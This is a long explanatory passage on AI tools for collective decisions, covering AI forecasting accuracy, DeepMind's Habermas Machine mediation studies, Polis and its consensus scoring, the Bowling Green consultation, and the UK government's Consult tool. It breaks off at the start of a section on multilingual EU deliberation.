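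The trial also bears on the earlier worry that a shared adviser could make every forecaster more accurate but their combined forecast worse. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the biased assistant did better individually than the control group, but the error of their combined forecast was 0.28, against 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the group with the good assistant. With that question included, the biased assistant's group had the best combined forecast. Five or six questions are too few to settle the matter, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The survey suggests combining forecasters that make different mistakes, because a weaker forecaster with independent errors can improve the combined forecast more than a stronger one that repeats what the others say.

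GPT-4-Turbo was a much weaker forecaster than the systems of 2026. As models improve, adding human judgment may start to make forecasts less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft study led from the University of Michigan, compared models' and people's predictions of which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking, while the best of three trained investors reached 0.45. Combining those two rankings gave 0.67, so adding the human made the model's forecast worse.

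However, the researchers merged the rankings afterwards, and the investor and the model never discussed a project. An expert who could give the model new information might help more. Kickstarter also suits AI forecasting because every project has a clear written description and its outcome is known within weeks.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did let people work with the models. In this pilot, 77 people in small teams forecast questions from a prediction market, some with AI and some without. Multiplied by 100, the average Brier score was 14.7 for people working without AI and 5.5 for the models alone. The people with AI fell into three groups:

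- Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer and averaged 10.4.
- Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and averaged 31.7, worse than always saying 50%.
- Nine argued back and forth with the model and averaged 3.8, better than any of the four models alone.

Ming sorted people into these groups after watching how they worked, so the scores don't show that arguing with a model makes people more accurate. Curious and intellectually humble people may be more likely to argue with one. The last two groups had only nine people each, so the figures could change a lot in a larger study. Still, the second group's results should worry anyone who plans to have officials check their views with an AI, because officials usually have a view before they ask.

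Ming also tried a model that asked questions and withheld answers. More of its users reasoned with it (30% instead of 21%), but users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. It may be hard to get people to use a tool that makes them think.

### Questions that policy depends on

Most of this evidence concerns questions like "Will X happen by December?" The minister has to choose, so she needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI accident is if she renews the ban and if she lets it lapse. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told him that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI still lagged behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they were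 preparing a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead her. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and that governments are more likely to renew the ban when they see signs of danger:

| | Very dangerous | Fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the government renews the ban | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of an accident with the ban | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an accident without it | 40% | 4% |

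In these invented figures the ban halves the risk in both cases. But three quarters of the renewals happen when AI is very dangerous, so the chance of an accident given renewal is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%.

Only one in eight of the lapses happens when AI is very dangerous, so the chance given a lapse is

0.125 × 40% + 0.875 × 4% = 8.5%.

These answers would earn a forecaster an excellent score, but a minister who took them at face value would drop a ban that works. She needs a causal forecast, which compares what happens with and without the ban while everything else stays the same. Weighting the dangerous and safe cases equally gives 11% with the ban and 22% without it.

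An AI forecaster could approach this by answering the conditional question separately for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but not for software. The method fails if the list of circumstances leaves out something important, such as intelligence that the government has but the forecaster doesn't. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

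Scoring causal forecasts is difficult because we can't observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The institute's researchers are trying to score them in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. That would at least show whether an AI can tell the two kinds of question apart, although governments are less predictable than Freeciv.

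Forecasts about AI have a poor record. Alexander says that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Their usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, may suit elections better than a fast-changing technology. The underestimates could also be one long run of bad luck, because errors about different AI abilities tend to be correlated. Either way, a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence would be relying on AI forecasters in the subject where they have earned the least trust.

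Long-range forecasts by AI are even less well tested. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score them over several years. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thought people were still better at long-range forecasts. Researchers could in principle train a model only on old documents and ask it to forecast the decades that followed, provided they kept all information about later events out of the training data.

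The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for underestimating the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the forecaster's Brier score. The gap in Brier score between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 250 times larger. A system could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about every catastrophe and still rank near the top of a leaderboard, even though a government might spend billions to reduce a 1% risk and nothing on a 0.1% risk.

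### Getting a forecast to a decision-maker

Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, argues that besides a probability, decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change its chances, and how the alternatives compare. AI forecasters may help more with these questions than with accuracy, because they can answer follow-up questions in minutes. But a clear explanation based on wrong reasons could make a bad forecast more persuasive.

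Governments have tried to use numerical forecasts before, for instance through the US intelligence community's prediction market. There is much less documented government use of AI forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but doesn't name the questions or any decision that changed as a result. Preseen's co-founder told the paper that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Unlike a fund, which loses money when it ignores a good forecast, a minister may face no consequences for doing so.

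Alexander doubts that better forecasts will change much, since politicians already ignore experts they could consult. As an example from his own behaviour, he describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The forecasts were 1% from FutureSearch's system and 2.2% from Preseen's. People in his movement had been putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he dismissed the forecasts on the grounds that the question lay outside what these systems do well.

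He may well be right, given their record on AI. But an official could use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome forecast. As one safeguard, the minister could write down, before she sees the forecast, whether she trusts the system on this kind of question and what probability would change her mind.

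## AI mediation in small groups: the Habermas Machine

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether the minister should renew her ban, because people might still disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of an accident. An AI mediator drafts statements that a divided group might jointly endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known one and called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They credit him with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

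The machine imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Group members never speak to one another.

### How the machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people discusses one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It takes about 15 minutes:

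1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few statements for the group to see.
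5. Members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the favourite. The machine then drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques, and members rank those too.
7. Members choose between the first favourite and the revised one.

The second model gives every statement a score for each member. DeepMind trained it on the rankings of earlier participants, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If a member's scores for two statements are r₁ and r₂, the chance that the member prefers the first is

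1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is about 73%.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are discussing the AI ban, and the first model has drafted three statements. Statement A would renew the ban for two years, fund research on control and then review the policy. Statement B proposes the same thing in slightly different words. Statement C would let the ban lapse. The second model predicts these rankings:

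| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | A | B |
| Cara | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, the three statements would tie, even though two of the three people want the two-year renewal. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. A beats B by two votes to one, because Ann and Ben prefer A, and A beats C by two to one, because Ann and Cara prefer A. A therefore wins, and it would also have won if the model had never drafted B. (When no statement beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win.) Since one model writes all 16 drafts, many may be near-copies, and a rule that let them split the vote could reject the most popular idea.

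This simulated election seems to matter more than the drafting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the election did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. The team found this by removing parts of the system to see what each contributed.

### What the experiments found

DeepMind ran its experiments in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a large bonus for writing statements that their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

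The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The comparison also had no critique round, which is where a skilled mediator might do best. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the humans' 105, and people rated longer statements higher. After a statistical correction for length, people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

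The critiques helped. In three further samples, with a total of 1,692 people, group members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have favoured it simply because they had worked on it, so the team ran another test in which a version of the machine that was not given the critiques wrote some of the later statements. People ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

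Group members' views also moved closer together. The team measured this as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 and one split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise amounts to roughly one net switch for every five discussions. In the first of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

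The groups may have converged because they had a mediator, whether human or AI. When another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, their groups were as divided afterwards as before, so reading other people's opinions doesn't explain the convergence. The AI may not be essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

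People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority grew in 20–26%. The machine doesn't seem to have caused this shift by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each text on a scale from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the group statement. The minority made up 29% of members on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statement. Its influence rose to 36% after the critiques.

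### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a stricter test, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier groups had, and views within their groups converged in the same way.

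Opinion in the assembly as a whole also shifted on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

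Four of the five shifts are in a direction usually associated with the political left, which could reflect a slant in the model. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups tended to move in the direction the machine's statements leaned. They found no significant link, but their estimate was slightly positive and they could have missed a modest effect.

The asylum result would matter a great deal in a real assembly because a minority view became the majority view. But real assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, and this one did not. The ratings don't show whether its members discovered considerations they had neglected or moved towards a well-written paragraph.

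### Agreement without better information

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all believe, wrongly, that researchers have nearly solved the problem of controlling larger AI systems. The machine would probably write that into the group's statement, and all three would approve. It cannot check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. In their 2026 follow-up, they explain that they set aside the quality of information to concentrate on combining opinions fairly.

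A group can therefore agree more without becoming any wiser. The experiments didn't measure whether people knew more after a discussion or whether their positions were more correct. Participants rated their positions only immediately before and after each session, so the experiments also didn't measure whether anyone still held the new view a month later. No institution was going to act on the answers, so there was no resulting decision to evaluate.

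The participants may also have been more honest because no real decision was at stake. If the group's statement were going to the minister, Ben could exaggerate how extreme his view is to pull the statement towards him. The machine assumes that people are sincere. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues leave open how well it would work when they aren't, and whether people would take part in good faith once the political stakes were real.

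Researchers could test directly whether mediation spreads knowledge by giving one member of each group an important, accurate fact and another member a plausible falsehood, then checking which of the two reaches the final statement and what everyone believes a month later. They could also use the Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether people's policy preferences fit their stated reasons better after mediation.

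A related experiment suggests that the result might disappoint. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a position paper on AI and democracy, describes a study by Enríquez in which a language model asked people to spell out the arguments for their own view and offered no information. People's positions became less extreme because they got better at seeing other perspectives; the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. Seeing other perspectives is valuable in itself, especially on moral questions, but a more moderate view isn't always better supported.

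### Have the participants exchanged reasons?

Some critics object to calling this deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods, making policy by typing to a machine. He thinks people discover what their opponents value through the friction of a real argument. He also points out that DeepMind never measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Without such gains, he argues, the machine may produce only an "illusion of consensus". He also worries that people who see a machine as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

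Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing opinions and rating statements in isolation. He adds that the AI sets the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions and people only removed unsuitable ones. An assembly could easily fix the agenda problem by choosing its own questions, but the isolation is harder to fix because it defines caucus mediation.

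The machine's name is also disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for deliberation, not its aim. Roughly, people need to agree on some things, such as owing one another reasons, before they can argue productively. On this view, a system that searches for the statement most people will endorse wrongly treats consensus as the goal.

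In the January 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground, which is less than consensus, consists of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement of common ground could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for a later meeting. They want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals to criticise, amend or reject. They concede that caucus mediation does little to build trust and empathy, but note that it frees people from the pressure to please others in the room. They think experiments should determine whether trust and empathy are necessary for a good proposal, or for people to keep to it later.

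This is a fair answer to the charge that the machine has to manufacture unanimity. It is less convincing as a description of the machine they tested, which picks the statement its model expects people to rank highest. That rule does not favor stating a disagreement sharply. If Ann and Ben both preferred a paragraph that avoided the hardest question, such as who should bear the cost of the ban, that paragraph would tend to win. The follow-up itself warns that the same rule might lead to short, bland statements in large groups.

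The dispute is about why people changed their minds. Participants converged after reading the machine's statements, but not after reading each other's reasons without a mediator. Perhaps a good statement presents an opponent's reasons in a way that helps people understand them. In support of this, people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the others' original views. But the same pattern would appear if people merely liked a fluent compromise and adjusted their ratings to match it. Asking participants to explain the other side's case before and after mediation would help distinguish between these explanations.

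It may help to have the AI look for existing agreement instead of writing a consensus statement. Enríquez and colleagues prefer systems that search participants' writing for opinions both sides already share, because everything the group endorses then comes from a person. They warn that a system that generates the consensus itself may deprive people of the learning that makes agreement worth having. But a system that only selects from what people have written can't propose a compromise nobody has thought of, and finding such compromises is one of the main reasons to hire a mediator.

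### What researchers have built since

Both of the Habermas Machine's models were versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. In the original tests, the model that predicts members' rankings did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training for the task. This suggests that training on people's actual rankings helped more than size. Chinchilla and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

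DeepMind has so far used the machine only in experiments, and the published replications appear to be its own. It released the questions and data, so others could repeat the work. Researchers have also taken the idea in different directions. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that leaves the drafting to the user. It uses interviews with real people to predict how a population would react to a policy, and shows the reasons behind each reaction. Users can change the policy and see how support shifts, which lets them practise finding a compromise.

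By contrast, *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, on the grounds that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but hardly any for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. This would make it easy to consult far more people, but a person whose representative does the arguing has no occasion to learn from it. Like an automated negotiator, the system would no longer count as a bounded tool if a representative could commit its owner to a position without asking.

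*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. On many topics organisers could correct for this, but it would seriously bias a decision about whether to ban powerful AI, because the people most likely to stay away would tend to be on the same side.

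### Losers' consent

However well people deliberate, the minister must eventually renew the ban or let it lapse, and some people will lose. Political scientists call those people's willingness to accept the decision as legitimate losers' consent. A ban on training large AI systems would depend heavily on it, since developers who think the decision unfair have more reason to evade the ban.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help with this. In their system, an AI interviewer talks with people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on policy. A visualisation then shows the interviewees as figures on a chart, arranged by each person's support for a proposal, as predicted by a language model. Users can click on a figure to hear that person describe relevant experiences. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the system doesn't look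 for agreement.

The researchers randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to have the interview, the visualisation, both or neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the visualisation trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, but this effect was smaller (0.34) and narrowly missed statistical significance. Their support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change. This is almost the reverse of DeepMind's experiment, because people kept their opinions but became more accepting of defeat. That may be more useful for disagreements about values, which can persist even when people understand each other.

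The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust. It even seemed to weaken the visualisation's effect on trust, which fell from 0.71 to about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took losing worse. If so, asking citizens for their views at length may backfire when a government decides against them. The comparison also somewhat favours the visualisation, because people who didn't see it got hardly any explanation of the decision.

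The result can also be read in a more worrying way, because the visualisation raised trust in a decision that the researchers had fixed in advance. No real vote had taken place. The researchers arranged for everyone to lose, and they chose which figures appeared on each person's chart so that the crowd seemed to favour the outcome. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to defeat, but a government could build trust in the same way by showing only selected interviews, even if each one was sincere and moving. Before anyone takes the public's trust as a sign that a decision was fair, someone independent would need to check the display against the full set of interviews and the actual vote.

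## Public consultation at scale: Polis, Bowling Green and the UK's Consult

The Habermas Machine works with about five people at a time. The minister could hear from 50,000 people about her ban by opening a public consultation, but somebody would have to read the replies. As Enríquez and colleagues point out, people in open comment periods state their own views but rarely engage with anyone else's, and agencies struggle to find what is useful among so many near-duplicates. A platform called Polis has people vote on short statements instead of writing long replies. Consult, which the British government built, lets people write what they like and uses a language model to sort the replies.

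### How Polis works

Polis dates from 2012. Participedia's *Polis* (2023) traces the idea to the protests in Iran in 2009–10 and to Occupy Wall Street, where large crowds had no good way to find out what they collectively thought. A consultation runs roughly as follows:

1. The convener, meaning whoever runs the consultation, writes some opening statements, such as "The government should renew the ban for five years". Participants can add their own. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page, by the platform's developers, gives a limit of 140 characters.
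2. The software shows each person one statement at a time, in a partly random order. The person clicks agree, disagree or pass, and cannot reply.
3. The votes go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything, so the software fills the gaps with estimates.
4. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most, and the software plots everyone on a flat map.
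5. A clustering method sorts people who are close together on the map into between two and five opinion groups.
6. The software gives each statement a consensus score.

To calculate the score, Polis first estimates how much each group agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers prevent overconfidence when there are few votes. If two people have seen a statement and both liked it, its estimate is 75%, not 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

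Suppose 1,000 people vote on statements about the AI ban and fall into two groups. One statement would renew the ban for five years, and the other would require an independent safety review before any decision.

| | Agree in group A (800 people) | Agree in group B (200 people) | Total agree votes | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the ban | 760 | 20 | 780 | 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10 |
| Require a review | 560 | 150 | 710 | 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52 |

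The ban gets 70 more votes, but the review wins easily because both groups accept it. The Computational Democracy Project wanted this result. Its score lets even one small group, if united, keep a statement from ranking high, so that large groups can't simply get their way. This is a form of bridging, which means ranking contributions by agreement among people who usually disagree. (The fact-checking system Community Notes uses another form.)

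### How much depends on the groups

The score is only as reliable as the groups, which are less stable than they look. Suppose the software divides group A into a part with 600 people and a part with 200, and most of the opposition to the review comes from the smaller part. The review now has the support of 540 out of 600, 20 out of 200 and 150 out of 200, and its score drops to 0.07. If the ban has the support of 570, 190 and 20 people in the same groups, it scores 0.09 and now ranks first, although nobody has changed a vote.

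*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous version, so the groups depend partly on the order of events. It also never finds fewer than two groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, 42 had a different number of groups, usually a larger one. He doesn't claim that his groups are more correct. But when a convener reports that "the public divides into three camps", that number may depend as much on the software as on public opinion.

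For a similar process, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses max-min bridging agreement, which is the level of agreement in whichever group likes a statement least. In the first example, the review would score 70% and the ban 10%. Unlike a product, this score doesn't fall merely because there are more groups. But it still depends on how the software draws the groups, since the two statements would tie at about 10% in the three-group version.

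*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Gelauff found that in conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on only about 15% of the available statements.

Polis also influences which statements people see. Under the formula it used from 2018 to early 2025, a statement that all of its first ten voters liked had 121 times the weight of one that all ten disliked, other things being equal, so unpopular ideas soon became hard to find. A software error then made the order random until July 2026. Conveners also rejected about 45% of submitted statements overall, although the share was lower in a typical conversation.

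### Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology movement started in 2014 at a minister's invitation. In 2015 they used Polis to ask drivers, passengers and anyone else interested how Uber should be regulated. Participants disagreed about whether Uber was welcome but largely agreed on conditions, such as proper insurance and licences for drivers. Officials, Uber and taxi companies then discussed these conditions in a public meeting, and the government wrote several into its rules.

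Polis therefore only identified the points worth discussing, and people with a stake in the outcome then argued about them face to face. The case is good evidence that officials can use what Polis produces. It is weaker evidence that the rules were better than a ministry would have written alone, because nobody knows what a ministry would have written. Saving time was not the aim, since a ministry could have drafted rules faster without consulting anyone.

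By 2018 vTaiwan had taken on 26 issues, and its organisers said about 80% had led to government action. It then declined. It relied on volunteers, and officials had no duty to use it or respond to its results. Much public participation moved to Join, a government platform on which a petition with 5,000 signatures obliges the relevant ministry to reply. Join requires less reasoning from the public than vTaiwan did, but it gives people a more reliable way to get an answer.

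vTaiwan has not disappeared. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in which Polis reported five opinion groups. The organisers took the most divisive statements to a workshop, where people voted on them before and after discussing them. This seems a sensible use of the software, because the groups set an agenda and people can still challenge it.

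### Bowling Green

In early 2025 local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted from the area over the next 25 years. The leaders expected its population to roughly double in that time. Nearly 8,000 people, equal to around a tenth of the city's population, took part over about a month. They submitted about 4,000 ideas through Polis and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used a language model to sort the ideas into topics and summarise where people agreed and disagreed.

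This was a remarkably high turnout for a local planning exercise. Jigsaw reported that more than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them, and people agreed, for instance, on bringing in more medical specialists. But agreement is common on Polis. Across Gelauff's conversations, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. Residents can support more doctors, better pavements and new restaurants without saying what the county should give up to pay for them, so even with a list of 2,000 popular ideas, officials still have to make most of the difficult choices.

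The results went to volunteer groups working on the area's long-term plan. The plan runs to 2050, so it is too early to say whether the results improved it.

The software may also have saved less time than it seems. At up to 140 characters each, 4,000 ideas come to no more than about 95,000 words, which one official could read in a day or two. The software probably helped most with sorting the ideas, matching them to a million votes and drafting a report, which would have taken an official much longer. Without it, a small county might not have attempted the exercise.

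### Consult

Consult is a clear example of a bounded tool. It sorts the long written answers that British government consultations attract in large numbers. A language model reads the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes. Officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Officials can check the assignments and see how often each theme occurs.

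The UK government first tested Consult on a live consultation in 2025, when the Scottish Government asked about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. More than 2,000 people and organisations replied. Human reviewers checked the model's work, and its F1 score in the published evaluation was 0.76. The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. If the humans and the model each assigned 100 labels and 76 were the same, the score would be 0.76.

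Roughly a quarter of the labels in that example would be wrong, but human coders also disagree about which theme an answer belongs to, and the evaluators found that the errors made almost no difference to which themes were most common. Consult may therefore be good enough for a minister to learn what most people are worried about. The finding is little evidence that Consult would pick up an unusual point that only three people made, because losing that point would hardly change the ranking.

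The Scottish Government later introduced a bill to regulate these procedures, which it had already proposed to do. The evaluation compared labels, not decisions, so it can't show whether the bill would have been different if people had read every answer.

The government has since reported a much larger use, in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales, in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations, or 150 days each. These are its own figures, and the saving depends on how carefully officials keep checking. If they stop reading the answers because the tool seems reliable, they will save more time but be more likely to miss mistakes.

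### What AI summaries leave out

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, ran the most thorough test of such summaries. They collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions from people in the United States and had 4,500 others rate AI summaries of them. They then trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

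To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues asked 1,000 more people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Each person also said whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The best and worst models' overall scores were only 0.07 apart, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem. When they used software to identify unusual opinions on all ten questions, they found an average gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

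Some of this is unavoidable because a short summary has to leave something out. People can also be wrong about whether they are in a minority. The automatic judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though the general-purpose models tested as judges did much worse. Newer models may do better, but the consistency across 18 models from several companies suggests a general tendency.

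The evidence that the order of comments affects a summary is weaker. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on up to 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for those near the beginning or the end, although their abstract warns that summaries may depend on order. An agency could easily check its own tool by shuffling the responses and running the tool again.

Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. By then people may have been mostly repeating one another, or the models may be unable to use what the next 200 people add. If the second explanation is right, a summary of 50,000 consultation responses could be no richer than a summary of a few hundred.

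These faults are easier to catch with Polis than with Consult. If a model leaves a minority's favourite statement out of a report on a Polis conversation, anyone with the data can look up the votes. Consult's counts come from the labels a model gives to written answers, so checking them means rereading the answers.

### When AI writes the submissions

Fake submissions are older than modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student sent more than 7 million under invented names. Many of the fakes repeated the same wording, which made them easier to detect.

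Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the comments the government received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance, and far better models are now available to anyone. Weiss told the officials what he had done, and they set his comments aside.

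How much damage machine-written responses do depends on what officials want from a consultation. If they want arguments, a good one is still good when a machine wrote it, and a carer with little time or poor English who uses a chatbot to explain her problem improves the consultation. But if officials count responses, a campaign can invent a majority. Invented testimony may do the most damage, because a minister who reads that a nurse saw an AI system harm a patient learns something only if the nurse exists.

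Even honest use of chatbots could mislead officials. If thousands of people ask the same few chatbots to help with their answers, they may give similar reasons, and officials will mistake these for thousands of independent opinions. This is the same problem as the 100 forecasters with one adviser, except that officials may not know people used chatbots.

Polis gives less weight to fluent writing because it counts votes, but one person can vote as several. It was built for easy access and usually recognises people by a browser cookie. Its consensus score could make this problem worse. Suppose someone adds 200 fake voters to the first example above, all rejecting the safety review, and the software puts them in a group of their own. The review's score falls from 0.52 to less than 0.01, even though 710 of the 1,000 real people support it. An attacker needs only enough accounts to form a group,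 not a majority. Checking identities would help, but it would also put off some of the people a consultation most needs to hear from.

### Wiser, or only more representative?

Consulting more people may lead to wiser decisions because useful knowledge is scattered. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows something important about the ban, such as how companies could evade it. A consultation of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone who knows. With 3,000 people, the chance is about 95%. No expert panel can match this if the knowledge comes from doing a particular job or living in a particular place. People may also propose options that officials hadn't considered, as participants in Taiwan did when they moved the argument from whether to allow Uber to the conditions for allowing it.

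However, most participants contribute very little reasoning. The median first session in Gelauff's data lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten participants came back. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) classes Polis as "aggregative", in contrast to platforms that map arguments. Polis collects opinions people already have and, like the Habermas Machine, cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

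Random sampling is a better way to get representative views than mass consultation. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates public opinion to within about three percentage points. Fifty thousand volunteers may be much further off if people who care about AI are more likely to respond, and adding more volunteers doesn't remove the bias. People also don't necessarily feel represented by the result. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

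So if the aim is wisdom, the main reason to hear from so many people is to find the few who know something others don't. Current tools are least convincing at this, because their summaries tend to leave out unusual views and can do so even when the F1 score is high. The minister would do better to use a random sample to learn what the public values, and the open consultation to ask what she has missed. She could then have the model list every distinct factual claim, including those made by only one person, and have officials check the ones that would change her decision.

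## Deliberation across languages

The minister's ban would achieve little if developers could move to another country, so the people who need to think about the ban together may not share a language. Machine translation could help them. It is a clear example of a bounded tool, because it turns one text into another and then stops.

The main European trial was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which the EU's institutions ran from April 2021 to May 2022 to find out what citizens wanted from the EU. Anyone could post ideas on its website in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and software translated them. Separately, four panels of randomly selected citizens met and spoke through professional interpreters. The conference ended with 49 proposals, according to the European Commission's *A unique pan-European democratic exercise*.

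### Who used the website

Kantar Public's *Multilingual Digital Platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022) counted 48,530 contributions, made up of 18,955 ideas, 22,570 comments and 7,005 events. Participation varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Contributions | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
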